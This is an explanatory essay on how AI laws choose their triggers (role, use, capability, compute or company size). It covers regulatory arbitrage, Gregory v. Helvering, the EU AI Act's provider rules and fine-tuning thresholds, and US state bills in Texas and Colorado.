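# Triggering AI obligations by function rather than legal form

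## What a legal trigger is and how companies avoid one

The trigger of an AI safety law is the fact that brings a person or organisation under its duties. It can be a position in the supply chain, such as selling an AI system, or something the system does or could do, or the size or spending of the organisation behind it. The European Union, California and New York have all passed AI laws since 2024, and they combine these triggers in different ways. The choice of trigger matters because companies can rearrange themselves, and if a company can escape its duties by redrafting a contract, the law doesn't provide the protection it was meant to.

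An employer that wants software to rank job applicants could have its own engineers build it, buy a finished product from a vendor, or pay a contractor to write it. Its staff could also download a model with open weights and adapt it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and change the model. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of data, perhaps the employer's past hiring decisions.

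Suppose that all four versions rank people identically and mark down anyone with a gap in their work history. A rejected applicant has the same complaint each time, which suggests that the employer's duties should be the same. But an employer that bought the product usually cannot see the training data or retrain the model, and the vendor can. Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that builds the tool is a "provider", while one that buys it is a "deployer" and has fewer obligations.

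### Trigger, duty-bearer and duty

Both answers to the hiring question are reasonable because they concern different things. The trigger is the fact that makes the law apply, here that software ranks applicants. The duty-bearer is whoever must then act, and the content of the duty is what they must do, here test for bias, keep records and tell applicants that software ranked them. A legislature could use one trigger for all four versions and still assign the testing to the vendor in one and to the employer in another. So someone who thinks duties should depend on what a system does and someone who thinks vendors are best placed to test may not disagree.

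The distinction between the trigger, the duty-bearer and the duty is easy to lose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, describes the design problem as working out "which entities must comply with which obligations". That question covers the duty-bearer and the duty, and the trigger, usually a numerical threshold, is treated as the tool for answering it.

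A law can lack force when a duty and the provision that enforces it have different triggers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies this problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of 2025. The bill would require any company developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce to hand over code, training data and weights on request. However, its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company that trained a very large model and used it only in-house would have to cooperate, but the ban would not apply if it refused.

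### Form, role, function and size

Legal form is the label or structure that parties give an arrangement in law, such as the wording of a contract, a trademark or a separate subsidiary. In AI, a model's licence is one example. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, escape some duties under the EU AI Act if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the Act does not exactly define such a licence.

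A role is a category of actor that a statute creates, with its own list of duties. A "provider", for example, develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The role therefore depends both on what an organisation does and on whose name the system carries, which is a matter of form.

Function means what is actually done, and here the debate gets muddled, because people use the word in three senses:

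- **Use** is the task to which someone puts the system, such as ranking applicants or marking exams.
- **Capability** is what the system could do, whether or not anyone asks it to. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed, would have covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, even if its own training had taken fewer.
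- **Conduct** is what the organisation does with the system, such as releasing it, fine-tuning it or running it internally.

Yew and colleagues describe a company that wants to sell AI to schools. Education is a high-risk use under the EU Act, so the company presents its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching. The law's heavier duties for high-risk systems may then no longer apply, even though the model's capability and, in practice, its use in the classroom are the same. "Function" can mean either use or capability, which can differ and would lead to quite different laws. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) means use and its consequences when it recommends choosing targets by "function", while somebody worried about a model that could help build a weapon means capability.

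Entity features are facts about an organisation as a whole, such as its revenue or research budget. A rule based on an entity feature could cover every company that spends more than a set sum each year on developing AI, regardless of which of its models caused concern.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and legislators like it because it can be counted. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But compute is an input, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis of how statutes might single out the most advanced models, treats it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

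### Regulatory arbitrage

A company can avoid a legal trigger by giving up the activity, or by keeping the activity and changing how the law classifies it. Law professor Victor Fleischer set out a general theory of the second approach in his 2010 article *Regulatory Arbitrage*. According to his abstract on TaxProf Blog (2010), regulatory arbitrage is possible when the rules that apply to a transaction don't match its economic substance. The parties then change its structure so that regulation costs them less, but "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats one of Fleischer's examples, of a company that would be better governed as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, even though its business is the same in either place.

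Besides moving between jurisdictions, as in the Bermuda case, companies can move between categories within one jurisdiction, and the choice of trigger matters most there. Pollman describes how Pandora, an internet radio company, bought a terrestrial radio station so that it could count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties. Yew and colleagues describe how seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain crops that were much like genetically modified ones but fell outside the EU's rules on genetic modification. Sellers of AI products have similar options. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an AI agent sold purely as a web service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, but come under it once the seller builds the agent into software that customers install.

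Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that competition does not remove the advantages of regulatory arbitrage as it does in ordinary financial arbitrage, where traders buy the cheaper version and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. Suppose a bank holds a $100 share and the capital rules add 1% to its cost, but would add only 0.5% to the cost of an equivalent derivative. The same economic position then costs $101 in one form and $100.50 in the other, and trading cannot close the gap, which lasts until someone changes the rule.

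Avoiding a legal trigger could save an AI company a lot of money. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the EU Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company therefore has reason to follow the letter of the law while arranging its affairs so that few obligations apply. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They acknowledge that little avoision of the EU Act had been documented when they wrote, so their catalogue consists of predictions supported by precedents from other fields.

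One of their examples is Workday, which sells recruiting software and has proposed AI policies that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. The company might then argue that the rule doesn't cover software that gathers AI signals for a recruiter to weigh. The applicant with the gap in her work history would be no better off, particularly because people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice.

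Companies don't exploit every gap. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists the constraints that Fleischer identified, which are legal limits, transaction costs, and professional, ethical and political pressures. Pollman adds that laws come in bundles, so a company that leaves a jurisdiction to escape one rule may also lose investors, staff or customers. Jordan Barry, replying to Fleischer, argued that where legal treatment follows economic substance, there is no gap to exploit. This is the main attraction of using function as a trigger, but the drawback is that someone has to determine what the substance is.

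### Gregory v. Helvering

Courts have been doing that for a long time, and the best-known American case is about tax. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the profit. The appeals court explained in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) that if United Mortgage had sold them directly, it would have owed tax on the gain, and she would have owed a surtax on the dividend that brought her the money.

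Under an exception in the tax statute, shareholders owed nothing on stock they received in a corporate "reorganization", which included a company's transfer of assets to a second company controlled by the same shareholders. So on 18 September Gregory set up the Averill Corporation in Delaware. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its stock to her. On 24 September Averill, which had done nothing else, dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to her. She sold them at once for $133,333.33 and declared a capital gain of $76,007.88.

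In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a taxpayer even though every step of her transaction fitted the words of the statute. Justice Sutherland accepted that taxpayers may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and he set her motive aside. He asked whether the transaction was "the thing which the statute intended". The statute covered the reorganisation of a business, but this transaction was only a transfer of shares "masquerading as a corporate reorganization". Gregory therefore owed tax as if her company, United Mortgage, had paid her a dividend.

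This is a substance-over-form test: the court looks at what the parties did and disregards the label they chose. It is narrower than it may sound. Gregory's wish to avoid tax was not why she lost, and an AI company that restructures partly because of a safety law would not lose for that reason either. Averill was also an easy case because it was an empty company that existed for less than a week. A court following *Gregory* might well leave alone a subsidiary with forty engineers and paying customers, even if its parent created it partly to keep each company below a spending threshold, because the subsidiary has a business. The legislature would then need a different tool, such as an aggregation rule, which counts affiliated companies together.

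### Rules and standards

Tests of substance also make outcomes less predictable. The Board of Tax Appeals had sided with Gregory before the appeals court reversed it, so two tribunals reached opposite conclusions about the same six days of events. She got a final ruling more than six years after the sale.

Legal theorists discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because its content is fixed before anyone drives. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and a court fills in much of its content afterwards. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply work out what it requires.

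A compute threshold is about as clear-cut a rule as AI law offers. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. They generally cannot measure its capabilities until the model exists. But a compute threshold would also give developers a reason to count their compute in ways that keep them below it. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who ran workshops on how to define frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), compared compute thresholds with the American requirement that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

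Precise thresholds also become outdated. US export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and the government had to keep raising the threshold because ordinary computers soon passed it. A fixed compute threshold for AI is more likely to become too high, because better algorithms let developers build highly capable models that fall below it.

Open wording also creates problems. Large developers under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act must review their risk assessments before deciding to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that neither statute defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether the term covers two hundred engineers relying on an unreleased model every day. This wording is harder to game than a numerical threshold because there is no number for a company to stay just below. But a company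 can act on the narrowest plausible reading until a court or regulator settles the meaning, so open wording limits evasion only if someone with authority later applies it.

Legislators can combine a numerical threshold with an open-ended test, and the law's reach then depends on whether a model must meet one condition or both. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 FLOP *or* of comparable performance, so it could include capable models below the compute threshold. In the final version, a newly trained model had to exceed 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition could only shrink the law's reach. Fine-tuned models had separate thresholds of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. These provisions were precise but complicated, which supports Kaplow's point that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate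 matters.

### Where the positions part

People who favour different triggers for AI mostly disagree about three questions, all of them older than AI.

*Gregory* is a single case with unusually bare facts. Employment law has a far longer record for judging whether tests of substance stop avoidance, because companies have often called workers self-employed and courts have often looked past the label. If employers responded by changing the facts just enough to fit the label, AI companies could do the same.

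Ranking applicants can do harm whoever does it, so a law can apply to that one activity. It is less clear that this works for a company that trains a frontier model, uses it to write the code for the next one and decides for itself which safeguards to switch off. Each activity might look tolerable alone, but if the combination is dangerous, that is a reason to regulate the organisation. Financial regulators have also debated whether to regulate banks as organisations or to regulate their individual activities.

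Finally, a regulator may be unable to find anyone to carry the duty. The person who fine-tuned a downloaded model may be anonymous, and the contractor who built the hiring tool may have closed down. Even with a well-known developer, the regulator may be unable to show that the duty applies if the trigger depends on facts that only the developer knows. Kwon and Casper describe this problem for models that stay in-house, where the regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that a law applies, but has no power to demand that information until it has done so.

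## The case for duties assigned by role

A law that assigns duties by role defines a few positions in the supply chain, such as selling an AI system or using one at work, and gives each position its own duties. A company that sells hiring software under its own brand can look up its duties before anyone writes code. It doesn't have to count arithmetic operations or guess how a court will later describe what the software does. Regulators also benefit because they can start with the company whose brand is on the product.

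European product-safety law has long assigned duties by role. The Austrian regulator RTR explains in its guide *Actors* that the AI Act's roles largely follow EU rules on products such as medical devices. Under the Lifts Directive, for example, a manufacturer is anyone who makes a safety component for lifts, or has one designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The AI Act defines a provider in almost the same way. Firms that already sell regulated products in Europe will find most of this familiar.

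### Four principles for dividing duties

Familiarity alone is a modest argument. Teichmann (2026) offers a better one in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, based on the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability.

The first argument for assigning duties by role is that each party controls different things. Whoever designs a model chooses its architecture and training data, so in the hiring example the vendor is best placed to stop the software from marking down applicants for gaps in their work history. The employer controls other things, such as which vacancies it uses the software for and whether a recruiter checks the ranking.

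The risks a party can foresee also depend on its role. A developer can anticipate the general faults of its model, while an employer knows who applies for its jobs. Teichmann argues that the employer should foresee the risk of discrimination in its own hiring and check for it.

Under the benefit principle, whoever gains from AI should pay for the precautions. If a bank saves money by automating credit scoring, it should spend some of the savings on compliance. Teichmann adds that if providers carried all the duties, deployers might use AI recklessly, reasoning that someone else had certified it.

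Capability concerns who has the skills and access to do the work. A developer has the researchers and computing power to probe a model for bias, while a customer that uses the model only over the internet cannot inspect its workings. But a hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients, which the developer cannot do for every hospital.

The Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate and robust shows how the principles combine. In Teichmann's account, the developer trains a robust model and discloses its known limits, the company that builds it into a product validates it for that application, and the deployer monitors how it performs. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

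This is a good argument for giving different people different duties, but a weaker one for using role as the trigger. In the EU Act, the heavier duties apply because a system is "high-risk". For stand-alone software, that mostly depends on whether its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment and education. The Act then assigns the duties by role, so it already combines intended use and role.

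The principles can also point to different people. A small company that adapts an open model for a niche market controls how the product behaves there and earns the profit, but it may be unable to fix a fault in the underlying model. Teichmann suggests such a company should document the limits, test the narrower use, and leave the underlying model to its developer. That seems sensible, but a statute has to define its categories in advance, and the Act assigns duties mainly by role, with only some allowance for size.

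### Conduct and form in the definitions

The EU defines roles as more than labels, so companies can't simply relabel themselves to escape them. The definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands.

The only formal element in the provider definition is the name or trademark. The rest describes conduct, and it applies whether or not anyone pays for the system. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use or starting to use it oneself.

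Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, argues that a company cannot escape its duties by outsourcing the programming while keeping commercial control, because the Act's wording covers commissioned development. An employer that pays a contractor to write its hiring tool would therefore normally be the provider.

A deployer is whoever uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. This definition has no formal element such as a trademark, registration or contract. RTR describes the deployer as whoever decides whether and how to use the system. Fabiano explains that a recruiter who has to use the software because her employer bought it is not a deployer, because the employer has the authority.

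The Act still relies partly on form, because a system's "intended purpose" largely determines whether it is high-risk. The Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. A system's classification therefore depends heavily on how the provider describes it. But sales statements count too, so a vendor whose manual rules out recruitment would struggle to argue that recruitment was never the purpose if its sales team demonstrates the product on a stack of CVs.

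### How Article 25 moves the role

The buyer of a lift does not usually retrain it. Buyers of software change what they bought all the time, and a law that fixed everyone's role on the day of sale would soon have the wrong people carrying the duties. Article 25 of the AI Act deals with this. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify the Act, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the consolidated text of 27 July. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these ways:

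1. Rebranding: it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. Substantial modification: it makes a major change to such a system, which remains high-risk.
3. Change of purpose: it takes a system that nobody had classified as high-risk, possibly a general-purpose one, and changes the intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding depends most on form. RTR calls the rebrander a "quasi-manufacturer" because it takes on the manufacturer's role without having developed anything. The rebranding provision applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. RTR paraphrases this as "irrespective of" such arrangements, which makes the rebrander the provider whatever its contract says. But lawyers often use "without prejudice to" for something they mean to leave intact, so a rebrander could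 argue that its contract puts the duties back on the original vendor. The provisions on substantial modification and change of purpose contain no such phrase.

A substantial modification is a change to a system, made after it is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. That assessment is the process of demonstrating that a system meets the high-risk requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

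This idea also comes from product law. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, condenses the Commission's general guide to product rules into a rule of thumb: a change is substantial if the product needs new safeguards because it has become riskier, poses a new danger or no longer fits its original risk assessment. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment, although under the guide the company does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

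A change of purpose may involve no technical change. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose AI system and uses it to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends the system a job description and CVs with a prepared prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist. The company has become the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not retrained anything. Informal use of a general assistant by staff is a harder case, which belongs with the arguments about use.

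### What the first provider still owes

Once another party becomes the provider in one of these ways, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information, technical access and other help. Schnurr observed in June 2026 that the scope of this duty was still undetermined. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and Council adopted the following month, made the duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

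The amendment supports the argument that duties should go to whoever has the information. A retailer that has become a provider may not know how the vendor trained the model, so the vendor has to tell it.

However, the vendor escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might therefore be enough to leave a new provider without the vendor's help. This exemption matters mainly for changes of purpose, because Article 25's rules on rebranding and substantial modification cover only systems that are already high-risk.

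Schnurr lists several uncertainties about the release, including where the vendor must put the restriction and whether technical safeguards must back it up. Another paragraph of Article 25, which has no matching release, requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on information and technical access. If a vendor has ruled out high-risk use but its system still ends up as a component of a high-risk one, the vendor might be released from helping as the original provider but still owe much the same help as a supplier.

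### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Article 25 covers AI systems. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025 and include documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the provider of a system and the provider of the model inside it can be different companies. The Act does not specify when someone who changes another organisation's general-purpose model (a downstream modifier) becomes the provider of the modified model.

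The Commission filled this gap in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the last being the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. As an indicative criterion, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original:

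*modification compute > original training compute ÷ 3*

The Commission reasons that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so meeting the criterion would take roughly a third as much data as the original developer used, far more than an employer's archive of past hiring decisions would contain.

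If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a software company uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of that amount, to adapt it for recruitment. The threshold for becoming the model's provider is 10^24 FLOP, so the company does not become one. If the developer never disclosed its figure and the company has no way to estimate it, the threshold drops to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the model is not in the systemic-risk category. The company is then over the threshold and becomes a provider, although it has done the same work.

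The fixed threshold is usually stricter, because it treats the original model as if it had only just qualified for its category. This gives modifiers a good reason to find out or estimate the real number. But a modifier's role can then depend on whether another company chose to publish it.

A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties in most cases, covering only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, though, the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* describes the cases in which modifiers become providers as exceptional.

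Who does the training matters, as well as how much they do. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model under the guidelines. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface, it may be unclear which of them modified it. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor. This is a question of fact that the wording of the contract does not necessarily settle.

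The criterion's main weakness is that compute measures the effort put into a modification and is a poor guide to its effect. Brief fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could add more risk than lengthy fine-tuning that improves its Finnish. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat whoever removed the refusals as a provider, but companies planning ahead will look at the number. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Almost a year after they were published, Teichmann still describes the threshold for fine-tuners as a grey area and suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed.

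An employer that fine-tunes a downloaded model to rank applicants is very unlikely to become the model's provider. It would still be the provider of the hiring system, and would have the duties that apply to providers of high-risk systems.

### A retailer changes its hiring software

Schnurr's paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) includes a hiring example that shows how uncertain these boundaries can be. A retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. The conformity assessment covers ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a set profile of skills. Later the HR department reconfigures the system to assess existing employees for promotion, using performance reviews and attendance records that were not in the original training data. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether they fit the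 position.

If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification, which would make the retailer a provider. Schnurr then considers four milder variants.

In one scenario, the retailer uses the system for every job it advertises, with no new data or features. The use is still recruitment, but ranking applicants for finance director is quite different from ranking applicants for shop assistant, and Schnurr finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within a single listed use. In another, HR periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. This may slightly change how well the system performs for different demographic groups, which the high-risk rules are partly meant to control, even though retraining sounds like maintenance.

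HR might instead use the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This could change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor could hardly claim that it didn't expect customers to change these settings, though it may not have tested every combination.

In the remaining variant, the vendor itself replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the change significantly affects accuracy. The vendor is already the provider, so no roles change, but it may need a new assessment, depending partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update.

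All these answers depend on what the vendor chose to cover in the first assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines in advance who will bear the burden of reassessment. A vendor that assesses its product for a narrow purpose saves itself work and makes it more likely that a customer's changes will count as unforeseen, which could turn the customer into a provider. A broader assessment requires more testing at the start but lets customers adapt the product more freely. Large retailers may be able to bargain for a broader assessment, but a small shop might not realise that this is negotiable.

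A long series of minor updates can also add up to a different system. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider checking periodically whether small changes have together become substantial, but warns about the cost. The paper generally favours keeping routine updates outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, although CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

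### Trademarks, contracts and disclaimers

One objection to assigning duties by role is that companies decide how to use their trademarks, contracts and disclaimers, and can do so with the law in mind. Fabiano replies that Article 25 makes accountability follow control, so roles depend more on what people do than on their formal designations. How well this works depends on whether a company tries to use a trademark, a contract or a disclaimer.

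Assigning duties by role works best when a contract misstates a company's role. The retailer's agreement might call it a "deployer" throughout, but if the retailer adds video analysis that the vendor never assessed, it will probably be a provider anyway, because an authority would look at what the retailer did to the software.

Trademarks are a harder case because the rebranding rule assigns the provider's duties according to a label, the name on the product. A vendor could let a small reseller put its own name on the hiring software. The reseller would then be the provider, even if it had only a handful of staff and no way to retrain the model, and the vendor that built the system would owe only cooperation. Teichmann's capability principle would instead assign the provider's duties to the vendor.

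Disclaimers raise a similar problem. Yew and colleagues describe a company that sells AI to schools but presents it as a general-purpose model. Suppose its terms also rule out high-risk uses, and a school sets the product up to mark exams. The school may well have become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the product's purpose, and the company can refuse to share its documentation. If the company had promoted the product for marking exams, the authorities could argue that this was always the intended purpose and that the company was the provider from the start, but they would first need to find the sales material.

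A disclaimer can be a reasonable limit on what a company answers for, rather than an attempt at avoidance. A company with thousands of customers may have little idea what they do with its system, and Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act for a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. The result for the school is the same either way. Article 25 is good at ensuring that a high-risk system has a provider, but less good at ensuring that the provider is the party with the information and control. Placing duties on that party was the main reason for assigning them by role.

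### When the rules apply

There is no enforcement record to show how authorities will handle such cases, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

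Guidance has been slow too. In May 2026, after delays, the Commission released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In June the AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain. A vendor that sells hiring software under its own brand can already be confident that it is a provider, but a retailer that retrains that software every year cannot be sure of its role.

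The transition rules also give vendors of hiring software a reason to launch early and describe each later update as minor. A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the cut-off date can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The full set of duties then applies.

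## The case for duties that follow what a system does

A reseller that puts its own name on hiring software can take over the provider's duties under the EU's AI Act, even though the software treats applicants the same way as before. People who want duties to follow what a system does object to such results, arguing that equally dangerous systems should carry the same duties and that a new name or contract doesn't change how dangerous a system is.

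Supporters of function-based duties disagree about whether the duties should depend on a system's use or its capability. The two tests can cover different systems, since a very simple program can be used to decide who gets a job, while a model that could help someone design a pathogen may so far have been used only to write marketing copy.

### Use triggers and capability triggers

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare a Ford F-150, a large pickup truck, with a small Fiat. Careful drivers taking F-150s down a narrow street at 10 mph create less risk than teenagers driving Fiats at 90 mph, and the same speed limits apply to both vehicles. Frazier and Reddie want AI rules to depend on context too, because a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one that stays in a research lab.

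The analogy is limited, because drivers of forty-tonne lorries need a special licence however carefully they drive, given what a lorry can do in a collision. And Frazier and Reddie suggest ratings rather than a legal trigger. Like the age ratings on video games, these would inform customers, in this case about where a model is reliable, and the industry could run them without a statute. A model trained mostly on records from North American hospitals, for example, might get a poor rating for use in rural African clinics.

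An essay in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as a precedent for duties triggered by use. HIPAA predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare, but it still governs how AI tools handle patient data because it regulates what happens to the data. Its duties also depend partly on role, however. They fall on "covered entities" such as hospitals and insurers, and on their contractors, so a fitness app can hold similar data without having the same duties.

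The case for capability triggers starts from a different complaint, that most laws on frontier AI identify the models they cover by training compute. A developer can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost, for example by distillation, in which the small model learns from the large one's outputs. As Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, models with identical capabilities may then be subject to different rules.

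Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants frontier models to be defined by the capabilities that create the risks. Congress would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, write the definition and update it regularly. The EU Act already does something similar by defining "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models.

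### Texas HB 1709 and the job advert

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that use triggers cover far too much and that large AI developers should be regulated as organisations instead. Their main example of a use trigger is HB 1709, a Texas bill introduced in December 2024. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems involved in important decisions about people. Legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework.

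The bill's reach depended on what counted as a decision. According to a summary by TCJL, a Texas legal-reform group, a decision was "consequential" if it had a major effect, legal or otherwise, on whether a consumer could obtain something on a list that included employment, insurance and housing, or on the price or conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan read this as covering the small choices that lead up to a final decision, and apply it to an employer that advertises a job on social media:

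1. The platform's algorithm selects who sees the advert.
2. People who never see it are less likely to apply, so the selection affects their access to employment.
3. Employment is on the list, so the algorithm has arguably made a consequential decision.
4. The employer is using the algorithm, so it must write an impact assessment and a risk management plan in order to post a job advert.

They add that the same could be true of an employer that uses a language model to help draft the job description. The employer would avoid these results only if a judge found them absurd.

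The example is weaker than it looks because the employer is a small business, and by Ball and Ramakrishnan's own account, the bill exempted small businesses. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* also covered an AI system only if it was "a substantial factor to a consequential decision". Whether the platform's algorithm meets that test depends on which decision counts, since it plays a minor part in whom the employer hires but alone determines who hears about the job. A cautious lawyer at a larger company might well recommend writing the assessment anyway.

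Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to the burden on companies that merely use AI. These companies would have had to answer technical questions that even expert researchers might struggle with, and some might have given up on AI. Others would have left decisions about AI to senior management, which could discourage the decentralised experimentation that helps a new technology spread. This is a good argument against attaching heavy duties to a long list of decisions, but it is less persuasive against use triggers in general, because a legislature could require only a short notice for the same decisions.

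The bill never became law, so no court had to interpret it. BillTrack50 lists it as dead on 2 June 2025. Texas passed a different AI bill, HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

### What Colorado kept

Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2024, imposing duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI. The governor signed it despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In April 2026 the AI developer xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened in support of the challenge. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 law was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan,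 *A view from DC*, 2026), so there is no record of what it would have cost or prevented.

Colorado's SB 189 changed companies' duties under the state's AI law much more than it changed what triggers them. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, find that the old and new laws cover decisions in the same areas, such as employment, lending and healthcare. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) therefore overstates the change in the trigger when it describes the revision as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Companies no longer have to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes or carry out annual impact assessments. The remaining duties are mostly to tell people about the software and let them challenge the result.

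Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people. A company could not avoid the law by arguing that a recruiter makes the final choice, as it might under a law that covered only a "controlling" factor.

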